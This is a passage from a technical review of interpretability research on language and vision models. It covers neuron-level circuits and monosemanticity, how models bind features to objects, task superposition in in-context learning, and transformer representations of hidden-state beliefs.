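A larger search is also more likely to turn up matches by chance. Meloux and colleagues explain that the brain scan of the dead salmon gave false results because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places it tested. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 458,752 MLP neurons. If one neuron in 100,000 matched a given concept by chance, a search of them all would find four or five. A match is therefore more convincing if it also holds on new text and changing the neuron has the expected effect.

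### Circuits with a few hundred neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, made such changes. They looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. The main task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and fixed all the others at their average activations. A circuit's faithfulness is

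(preference with the circuit − preference with everything fixed) / (preference of the full model − preference with everything fixed)

If the correct verb scores 4 points higher than the incorrect one in the full model, 3.8 points higher with the circuit alone, and 0 points higher with everything fixed, the faithfulness is 0.95. Arora and colleagues also did the reverse, fixing only the circuit. This should remove the difference in scores if no important neurons are missing from the circuit.

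About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from sparse-autoencoder latents needed a similar number. Earlier comparisons had favoured the latents partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together and has no privileged basis. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the output. The rest of the gap between neurons and latents closed when Arora and colleagues switched to a better method for estimating each neuron's effect.

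They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They selected 23 of the 257 important neurons for their especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Changing one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions they tried. The interventions are good evidence that the model uses these neurons, but the selection makes the circuit look tidier than it is.

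A small circuit also doesn't show that its neurons carry single concepts. In the universal-AND example with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons, about 40 neurons, or 1% of the layer, are enough to read the AND of any one pair of inputs. Yet each of those neurons responds to about 4,950 pairs. Researchers have to study the same neuron across many tasks to find out whether it is shared.

### Neurons with one main job

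Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, did a preliminary audit of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, by contrast, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

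Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to neurons that begin responding to related features during training. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. On this account, responses that look unrelated often have a common origin. The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one treats as a single concept. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

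Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also allows for superposition. If a neuron's positive activations carry one feature and its negative activations another, the two features are in superposition as an antipodal pair, like the two features stored in a single number in the toy model. If every pole in a layer carried its own single feature, the layer could hold twice as many features as neurons.

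*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, tested how well descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Given a description of a neuron, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which is a fairly easy test for the same reason that the paper-title neuron scored so well.

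In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. They found that most neurons had a single or dominant role, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

The studies so far mainly ask what makes a neuron respond. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. In most current models, a neuron's activation is

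a = SiLU(⟨g, h⟩) × ⟨u, h⟩

where h is the vector the MLP reads, g and u are trained directions, and SiLU is a smoothed version of the ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. However varied its inputs are, it can only add or subtract multiples of the same vector.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron's output is easy to describe, but its inputs look unrelated, and an automatically written description of when it responds doesn't mention John.

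Shone and Dunlap interpreted the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning, because a neuron that responds to unrelated phrases on different occasions could still add only one concept each time.

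Facts were spread across more neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented related concepts.

A second post, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested practical uses. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

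### How many neurons a token needs

Even if each neuron carried a single concept, a model could represent many concepts at once by activating many neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the expert neurons' activations on each token, or 320 neurons per layer, and the prediction loss rose by 2.9%. This count excludes an expert that processes every token, which they left unchanged.

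inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Spread over the largest model's 62 layers, that is about 4,600 neurons per layer.

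These counts, like counts of active latents, are not counts of concepts. But they do make it hard to interpret clean neurons as evidence for a serial state, because a serial state would need very few active neurons.

The post also reports that in two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method, rather than the router, grouped the tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models may therefore come from sorting the tokens first. It is not known whether this also applies to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

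### Where the findings conflict

A model can have MLP neurons that each carry a single concept and still have overlapping directions in its residual stream. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, but the residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors must overlap. This is consistent with the Claude 3 Sonnet results, in which most latents found in the residual stream did not closely match any one neuron. A tool for separating overlapping directions may therefore be useful in the residual stream even if it is unnecessary for the neurons.

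Gurnee and colleagues found many early-layer neurons that respond to unrelated phrases, whereas Cammarata thinks such arbitrary mixtures are rare. The difference in dimensions doesn't explain this disagreement. Ignoring weak activations wouldn't resolve it either, because some of the unrelated phrases activated the Pythia neurons more strongly than "social security" did. The models differ in age and size, and the Pythia models don't have gated neurons, so both findings could be correct for the models studied. Repeating the search for word combinations in the early layers of Qwen3-32B would help settle the disagreement.

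Colin and colleagues, in *Local vs Distributed Representations* (revised 2026), found that people could interpret directions from learned dictionaries more easily than individual neurons in image networks. The neurons could still be mostly understandable, and the result may not apply to language models. Cammarata argues that much of the mixing of concepts within neurons in an older image network came from flaws in its architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements.

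The BERT study showed that people also find patterns in the sentences that most activate random directions, so judgements of either kind need a control. The comparison would be fairer if raters didn't know whether each example came from a neuron, a dictionary latent or a random direction. The inneratom-ai group has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

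## Keeping track of which property belongs to which object

The eight-neuron code for coloured shapes had the same pattern for a red circle and a blue square as for a blue circle and a red square. This is an example of the binding problem, the problem of keeping track of which features belong to the same object.

### Adding and multiplying features

Suppose red, blue, square and circle have perpendicular directions in four dimensions, and a network represents a scene by adding up the features of its objects.

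| | Red | Blue | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **First scene (sum)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Second scene (sum)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both scenes give the same vector because addition discards which colour goes with which shape. Interference isn't the cause, since the directions are perpendicular and a probe can read every feature perfectly. A better decoder or a wider vector wouldn't recover the lost information. With six objects that all differ in colour and shape, 720 different scenes have the same sum.

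Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* avoids this by multiplying patterns with the tensor product before adding them. For each object, each unit holds the product of one number from the colour's vector and one from the shape's. If red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), square is (1, 0) and circle is (0, 1), each object becomes a two-by-two table, and the scene is the sum of these tables.

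| | First scene: square | First scene: circle | Second scene: square | Second scene: circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first scene gives the identity matrix, and the second gives its mirror image. To find the colour of the square, a decoder multiplies the matrix by the square's vector. The result is the matrix's first column, which is (1, 0) for red in the first scene and (0, 1) for blue in the second. If the vectors for square and circle overlapped by 0.6, the result for the first scene would be red at full strength plus blue at 0.6.

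Multiplying features takes more dimensions than adding them. If eight colours and eight shapes each have their own number, the network needs 16 dimensions to add them and 64 to multiply them. With eight sizes as well, it needs 24 to add them and 512 to multiply them.

### Serial attention in human vision

Another solution is to represent one object at a time. If the sum contains only red and square, both properties must belong to that object. In 1980, the psychologists Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed feature integration theory, which holds that people register simple features across the whole visual field in parallel but must attend to objects one after another to combine those features correctly.

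Some of the evidence comes from mistakes called illusory conjunctions. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical case, in which people see a green square and a red circle but report a red square. This happens when they have to answer quickly or attend to something else.

Visual search provides further evidence. People find a red T among black Ts about equally fast however many black Ts there are. A red T among red Ls and black Ts takes longer to find as the display grows, because neither colour nor shape alone identifies it. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) cites, for comparison, human data in which each extra item in this harder task, known as conjunction search, added 9.2 milliseconds when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. Serial search, in which people check items one by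 one, would produce a difference of this kind, because they would find the target about halfway through on average but would have to check every item to rule it out.

The slopes don't prove that the search is serial. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that a parallel process with limited capacity could also produce them. If all the items shared a fixed amount of processing, each would take longer as more were added.

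### Binding tags in language models

In the phrase "a red square and a blue circle", each word has its own token position and residual stream, so a language model doesn't have to fit the whole scene into one vector. The model still has to match each colour to its shape to answer a later question about one of them.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how it does this, mainly in LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta. In their main task, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then has to name the city where one of them lives. They propose that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the activations at each name and country:

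activation at country k ≈ vector for the country + country tag k

activation at name k ≈ vector for the name + name tag k

Here k is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at one country with those from a text that named a different country. The model then gave the new country's capital for that person and still answered correctly about the other person. The researchers also altered the position information so that the two countries, or the two people's names, appeared to have swapped places. This had little effect, so the tags are not just a record of word order.

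In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags. They estimated the difference between tags 1 and 2 by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. They did the same for names. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original text.

| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
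|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Use random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Swapping either set of tags reversed the pairing, and swapping both restored it. This is strong evidence that the model uses the tags, because a general disturbance would not cancel out when applied twice.

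The tags depend on the separate token positions. If the model added the two countries' activations together, the result would be the same with the tags exchanged:

(France + tag 1) + (Thailand + tag 2) = (France + tag 2) + (Thailand + tag 1)

Tagging by addition therefore works only while each item stays in its own vector. Unlike the tensor product, it needs no extra dimensions for each combination.

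Tags taken from other tasks also worked. With three pairs, where guessing would score 0.33, the model's accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own tags, 0.71 with tags from a task about coloured shapes and 0.31 with random vectors. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but they found a different mechanism in one question-answering task. The texts were also short and artificial. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models gather information about a whole group at its last item, such as "jam" in "Pete loves jam", so tags may be only part of the explanation.

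### One vector or many for an image

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and give each patch its own vector. Many also produce a summary vector for the whole image. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much each kind of vector reveals about which features belong to the same object.

Huang and colleagues made images with 18 objects, each a different combination of one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. Before seeing an image, an observer has 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which of the 64 possible objects it contains. They trained probes on the vectors from DINOv2-Large, a widely used vision transformer, and calculated how much of this uncertainty the probes removed.

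| Representation | Probe | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 14.3% |
| Summary vector | Quadratic (multiplies pairs of entries) | 44.9% |
| Summary vector | Deep network | 48.5% |
| All patch vectors | Attention, then quadratic | 92.2% |

Most of what the linear probe recovered followed from knowing which colours and shapes were present. Beyond that, it removed less than 1% of the remaining uncertainty about how they were paired. The summary vector isn't a plain sum of features, because a sum would leave nothing more for the other probes to find, but reading the pairings requires multiplication. Even a restricted quadratic probe, which combined one projection for each colour with one for each shape, removed about 39% of the remaining uncertainty. This suggests that part of the code resembles a tensor product.

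The patch vectors do better partly because there are many of them and the objects in these images didn't overlap, so each patch could show mostly one object. In a separate test with overlapping objects, the probes recovered less as more of each object was hidden.

Huang and colleagues caution that the model may not use all the information their probes can read. CLIP, which matches images to captions by comparing one vector for each, is an example. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) cites earlier findings that CLIP binds features within images and within text but fails when it has to match images to text.

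### Errors with several objects in 2024

Vision-language models take both images and text as input. Campbell and colleagues tested whether such models make the same kinds of mistakes as people who have no time to inspect each object. The main tests used GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the visual search test, each image contained 4 to 50 distractors, and half the images also contained a target. All four models were perfect at finding a green circle among red circles, regardless of the number of distractors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects increased.

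In the counting test, images contained 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was high up to five and dropped sharply from six onward. Models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked alike.

The scene description test targeted binding most directly. Models had to list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which might lead a model to report a yellow X. Models made more errors in scenes with more triplets.

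In a task with three pairs of objects, GPT-4V listed all the features correctly in 85% of problems when one image contained every pair, and in 100% when each pair had its own image.

Campbell and colleagues argue that these errors come from sharing features between objects. A model that uses the same representation of red for squares and circles can apply what it learns about red to new combinations, but it risks mixing the objects up. This explanation fits the scene description errors well, although scenes with more triplets also tended to have fewer distinct colours and shapes. It fits the counting errors less directly, because counting identical objects requires keeping them apart but not matching colours to shapes. The comparison with hurried people is also loose. The models made mistakes in the search task even though they were prompted to describe each shape before answering, which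 let them go through the objects one by one in writing.

Later work examined the internals of open models. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that vision-language models bind features with spatial indices, which work like tags for locations, and traced binding errors to failures in this mechanism. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives objects similar vectors when they share a colour or shape. During a search, the model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

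### Performance in newer models

Small models still had difficulty with conjunction search. Zhang and colleagues showed the same displays, with up to 256 objects, to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models from 2025. The models' error rates reached 40–50% in the hardest large displays, where guessing would give 50%. Most conditions that were hard for people were also hard for the models, but in some of them the models, unlike people, nearly always answered "present" or nearly always answered "absent".

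Stronger models have largely solved the standard test. Wick found that on displays of 32 letters, GPT-4o performed at chance, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were both right 98% of the time. With only 50 such displays, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between GPT-4o and the other two is far too large to be due to chance.

Counting has improved less evenly. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng et al., 2026) measured the largest number of dots that each of nine models could count exactly at least 80% of the time. This limit ranged from 3 for Grok 4.20 to 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and about 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the best model gave the exact number only 52% of the time. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath et al., September 2026), a broader comparison, reports a visual counting score of 82.7 for GPT-6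 Astra, 69.6 to 80.3 for five other leading models and 94.0 for people.

Multimodal models still have difficulty with crowded photographs. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, asked models about the attributes of one object among an average of 48 others of the same kind. The best model answered about 53% of the multiple-choice questions on real photographs correctly. Marking the object in the image instead of describing it in words raised accuracy by about 15.5 points on average, so part of the difficulty is finding the right object.

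Models also struggle to tell when two appearances belong to one object. Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PhysCount* with photographs containing mirrors and glass, such as one that shows five cat shapes but only four cats. They asked roughly seven questions about each kind of object in a photograph, and one wrong count failed the whole set. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of 40 models, answered the whole set correctly in 13% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3%, compared with 96% for people.

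### Taking objects one at a time

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether serial processing prevents binding errors. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL to answer directly and another to first point to each object in turn by writing down its coordinates, colour and shape. After training on images with up to ten objects, the pointing version could also count 11 to 15 objects, while the direct version's accuracy fell to zero. The pointing version also attended much less to distractors.

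In Molmo, an open model already trained to point, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote each location. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates. This serial attention is therefore part of how Molmo points. Attending to objects one at a time may not explain all of the improvement in Qwen, because the training answers for the pointing version also contained far more information about each image.

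Without such training, the method is unreliable. Jia and colleagues let models place numbered tags on an image and look at the result before answering. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, this helped four of the nine models, but the improvement was statistically clear for only one. On the dot images, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 18%. Models that could point precisely benefited more, which is expected because a serial count fails if the model skips objects or marks them twice.

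A single vector can carry many features in parallel and still lose track of which ones belong together. Serial processing is one remedy, but multiplying features or keeping objects in separate, tagged vectors also preserves the pairings. Changing the input can help too. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) added visual structure to images, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on searches of 3D scenes from 0.80 to 0.86.

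The two strongest models in Wick's study seem to have solved the same search in different ways. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each extra item, much as people take longer when there are more items. People slow down even more per item when the target is absent, but GPT-5.5 added fewer tokens per item in that case, so it probably wasn't checking every item in turn. Claude Opus 4.8 typically used only about five tokens in total, too few to go through 32 letters in writing. Any search had to happen within a few forward passes, where attention can compare many patches at once.

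## Weighing several tasks or hidden states in one prediction

In a mixture of alternatives, unlike ordinary superposition, the items exclude each other. If the examples in a prompt could illustrate either of two tasks, the next answer will follow only one of them, but a good prediction has to allow for both. A vector can carry the alternatives as a weighted sum:

h ≈ h₀ + p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p_K v_K

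Here vₖ is the vector for alternative k, pₖ is its weight, and h₀ is the part that doesn't depend on the alternatives. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so raising one means lowering at least one other. With three alternatives, the possible mixtures fill a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one alternative, and the centre represents equal weights.

Ordinary superposition can fit more features than dimensions because few features are active at once. This may not hold for a mixture, which can give weight to every alternative. Representing every set of weights with a different vector takes K − 1 dimensions for K alternatives. Seven weekdays would need six, so the circle of weekdays, which has two, must give some different mixtures the same vector.

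### Examples of several tasks in one prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without instructions or further training, an ability called in-context learning. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested prompts that mix examples from several tasks. One prompt contained sums with answers in numerals, English, French and Spanish, 20 of each in random order, and ended with 91 + 83. Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. These probabilities come from a single prompt, so they can't be an average over prompts on which the model performed different tasks.

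Xiong and colleagues ran 100 prompts for each of four sets of tasks on Llama-3 70B, Qwen-1.5 72B and GPT-3.5. In every set, each model had a non-negligible median probability for at least two tasks. The probabilities were often uneven, even though the examples were always divided evenly among the tasks.

| Tasks in the prompt | How the models divided their probability |
|---|---|
| Add two numbers and answer in numerals, English, French or Spanish | Llama-3 favoured numerals and Qwen-1.5 favoured English; GPT-3.5 had no strong preference |
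| Give a country's capital, its continent or its name in capital letters | GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital |
| Copy the first number, copy the second or add them | Nearly all the probability went to correct answers |
| Give a word's first or last letter, in lower or upper case | The last-letter answers got almost none |

Xiong and colleagues call this task superposition. They distinguish it from feature superposition, since it is most visible in the model's output.

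A model doesn't need to see mixed prompts during training to behave this way. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, with 86 million parameters, to return one character from a string of eight. Each training prompt illustrated a single task, such as returning the second character. When half the examples in a test prompt returned the second character and half the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5. When the proportions changed, the probabilities changed with them. A second model, trained to add a fixed number from 0 to 9, behaved similarly on mixtures of "add 2" and "add 6".

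To study the effect of size, Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt mixed examples of six operations on a two-digit number, such as doubling or squaring it. They counted how many of the six correct answers were among the model's six most likely outputs. Larger models generally included more of them. The probabilities they gave the answers also matched each task's share of the examples more closely, whether the shares were equal, one task had half, or the shares alternated between 25% and 8%.

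### After the first token

A model that spreads its probability over the answers to four tasks still outputs one token at a time. If it starts the answer to 91 + 83 with "cent", French for "hundred", it will almost certainly continue in French. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse. A good predictor should behave this way, because the other three tasks would not have produced that word. Networks that feed a mixture back as the next input, covered in a later section, don't have to choose one token at each step.

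The collapse also affects what the probabilities mean. For an answer made of several tokens u₁, u₂ and so on, Xiong and colleagues calculated

P(answer) = P(u₁ given the prompt) × P(u₂ given the prompt and u₁) × …

The model computes every factor after the first at a position where it has already read the beginning of that answer. The French for every total from 100 to 199 begins with "cent", so the model could give "cent" a high probability before working out that the total is 174. A spread of probability over complete answers therefore doesn't prove that the model computed all of them in one forward pass.

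The network that returns single characters is a better test, because its whole answer comes from one pass. To give both correct characters a probability of about 0.5, it must have both available. But it might not be running two procedures, since one attention operation that divides its weight between the second and sixth positions would be enough. The addition network is harder to explain this way, because a simple blend of "add 2" and "add 6" would add 4. These results are good evidence that the networks don't commit to one task before computing the answer, but they don't show how separate the computations are.

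### Combining task vectors

Xiong and colleagues prove that a transformer could keep the tasks separate. Their construction has seven layers and uses one attention head for each task in every layer. (Heads are parallel attention units within a layer, each with its own queries and keys.) It works in four steps:

1. Each head applies its task to every example in the prompt.
2. The network compares the results with the answers given and marks the tasks that match.
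3. It averages these marks over all the examples. If 15 of 20 examples match addition, addition gets a weight of 0.75.
4. It applies every task to the final question and combines the answers using the weights.

The proof doesn't show that training finds this solution, so Xiong and colleagues also examined activations in Llama-3 8B. They averaged the activation vector at the last token of each prompt, such as the final "=", over 100 prompts with examples of one task. Inserting this average, called a task vector, into a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. In a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks, the vector for a prompt that mixed examples of two tasks lay roughly on the line between the two task vectors.

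They then inserted mixtures of two task vectors, λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂, and varied λ from 0 to 1. The model assigned probability to both tasks' answers, but it assigned more to irrelevant outputs than it did with mixed examples, and the balance between the answers followed λ less closely. Xiong and colleagues conclude that combining task vectors is enough to produce task superposition but doesn't fully explain it.

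*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the model's attention heads produce outputs that translate into words describing the task, such as "cities" when the task is to name a capital. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The intended task was to name the producer, Dodge, but the second example also fits naming the country, and the model answered "America".

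Ambiguous prompts like this one activated the heads for the intended task less, and the heads for the competing task more, than clear prompts did. In a separate experiment, strengthening the heads for the intended task corrected some of the model's wrong answers. Yang and colleagues describe the results on ambiguity as initial evidence. They did not test whether both tasks influence the answer to the same ambiguous prompt, which would require weakening each task's heads in turn.

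### Beliefs about a hidden state

The correct weights for a task mixture are hard to define in a commercial model, because nobody knows how often each task occurred in its training data. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using data generated with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between states that the observer can't see and emits a token at each step. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state, together called a belief, and updates the belief after every token.

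One of their processes, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the new state's own letter with probability 0.85 or either of the other letters with probability 0.075 each. The updated belief is

b′ = bT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of bT⁽ˣ⁾)

where b is the old belief and x is the new token. The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x.

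Suppose the observer starts with equal beliefs and sees A. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, the update is as follows:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Belief after allowing for a change of state | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Probability that this state emits B | 0.075 | 0.850 | 0.075 |
| Product of the previous two rows | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
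| **New belief (product divided by its total, 0.163)** | **0.355** | **0.593** | **0.052** |

State 2 is now most likely, but state 1 is still plausible because the process rarely changes state. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs produced by all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. They collected its 64-dimensional activation vectors a for all inputs of up to ten tokens and calculated the correct belief b for each. They then used linear regression to find the table W and the offset c that minimize the average of

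‖b − (Wa + c)‖²

When they plotted Wa + c for every input, the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually over training, and it remained when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal was therefore not an artefact of fitting a flexible map to the desired shape.

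For Mess3, though, a network that accurately predicts next-token probabilities already has enough information to recover the belief, because the probability that the next token is a given state's letter equals 0.114 + 0.659 times the belief in that state.

In a second process, different beliefs about the hidden state can lead to the same next-token prediction. The process emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The second bit is random whatever the first was, but the first still helps determine the third. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the full geometry, which appeared only when the regression used all the layers together. Across its layers,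 the network therefore keeps distinctions between hidden states that aren't needed to predict the next token.

It may not calculate them with step-by-step updates like the one in the table. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on another three-state process and found that it attended mostly to a few recent tokens. Its output weights almost matched those of the best linear formula using the last eight tokens.

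A probe can also compute part of a belief itself, so a belief that can be read from a network's activations was not always learned. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), Abdullah X trained small transformers on four-state processes. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about as well from untrained copies as from the trained ones, and a probe that saw only the last four tokens did as well or better. In Mess3, however, the fractal appeared gradually during training, which is evidence that training mattered there.

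### Several hidden processes at once

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes that ran in parallel. Three were versions of Mess3, and two were of a more general kind whose state also takes three numbers to describe. Each combination of outputs had its own token, for a total of 432, and a token's number gave no indication of the five outputs it represented.

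A network tracking five processes with three hidden states each could represent its uncertainty as a joint belief, which gives a weight to every combination of states and needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or as a factored belief, which keeps separate weights for each process and needs only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained transformer's activations needed 11 dimensions to account for 95% of their variance, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. The network still used the factored form when its residual stream had 480 dimensions, enough for the joint one. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly perpendicular.

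Such a network represents all five processes in parallel without competition between them, and within each process the vector represents several possible states at once. Neither kind of parallel representation requires superposition, because the processes hardly overlap.

The factored form has the same weakness as adding up colours and shapes. Suppose someone knows only that two lamps are either both on or both off, with equal probability. A factored belief records a probability of 1/2 for each lamp, as it would if the lamps were independent, and omits the fact that they match, which a joint belief includes.

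Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones to test whether networks factor their beliefs even when factoring loses information. The observer can't tell which tokens are random, and each token is informative about all five processes or none, so beliefs about the processes become correlated. Networks still came to use about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that number when 20% of tokens were random, but gradually used more dimensions when the share was higher. Recurrent networks showed a similar but weaker tendency. The 95% threshold could miss correlations that account for little variance, and these experiments measured the geometry without intervening on it.

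### Whether networks use the weights

Of the two original studies, the 2024 study of hidden processes has better evidence that a network holds several alternatives, because the researchers could compare the weights in each vector with exact values. But they didn't test whether the network uses those alternatives. Xiong and colleagues inserted mixtures into the model and found that its output changed. This shows how the model responds to an inserted mixture, which is weaker evidence that it relies on one when it reads mixed examples.

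Emneby, Yocum and Allen ran the missing test on the original Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They shifted its activations so that a probe would read a chosen belief, then compared the network's next-token probabilities with those the belief implies.

| How they found the directions | Squared error in reading the belief | Squared error in the output after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
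| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Training on the results of interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary regression, the method of the 2024 study, read the belief almost perfectly, but steering along its directions had virtually no effect. The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal axis of the activations, the weight is

covariance with the belief / (variance along the axis + penalty)

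Without the penalty, a probe can give a very large weight to an axis along which the activations hardly vary, even if that axis has only a tiny covariance with the belief. One such axis held about 92% of the ordinary probe's squared weight, and changing the activations along it had no effect. The penalized probe predicted the belief less accurately but found directions that affect the output.

This is good evidence that the network's predictions depend on the belief weights, including intermediate ones. But Emneby and colleagues intervened after the last layer, so the experiment doesn't show that the network uses the belief at one token to calculate the belief at the next.

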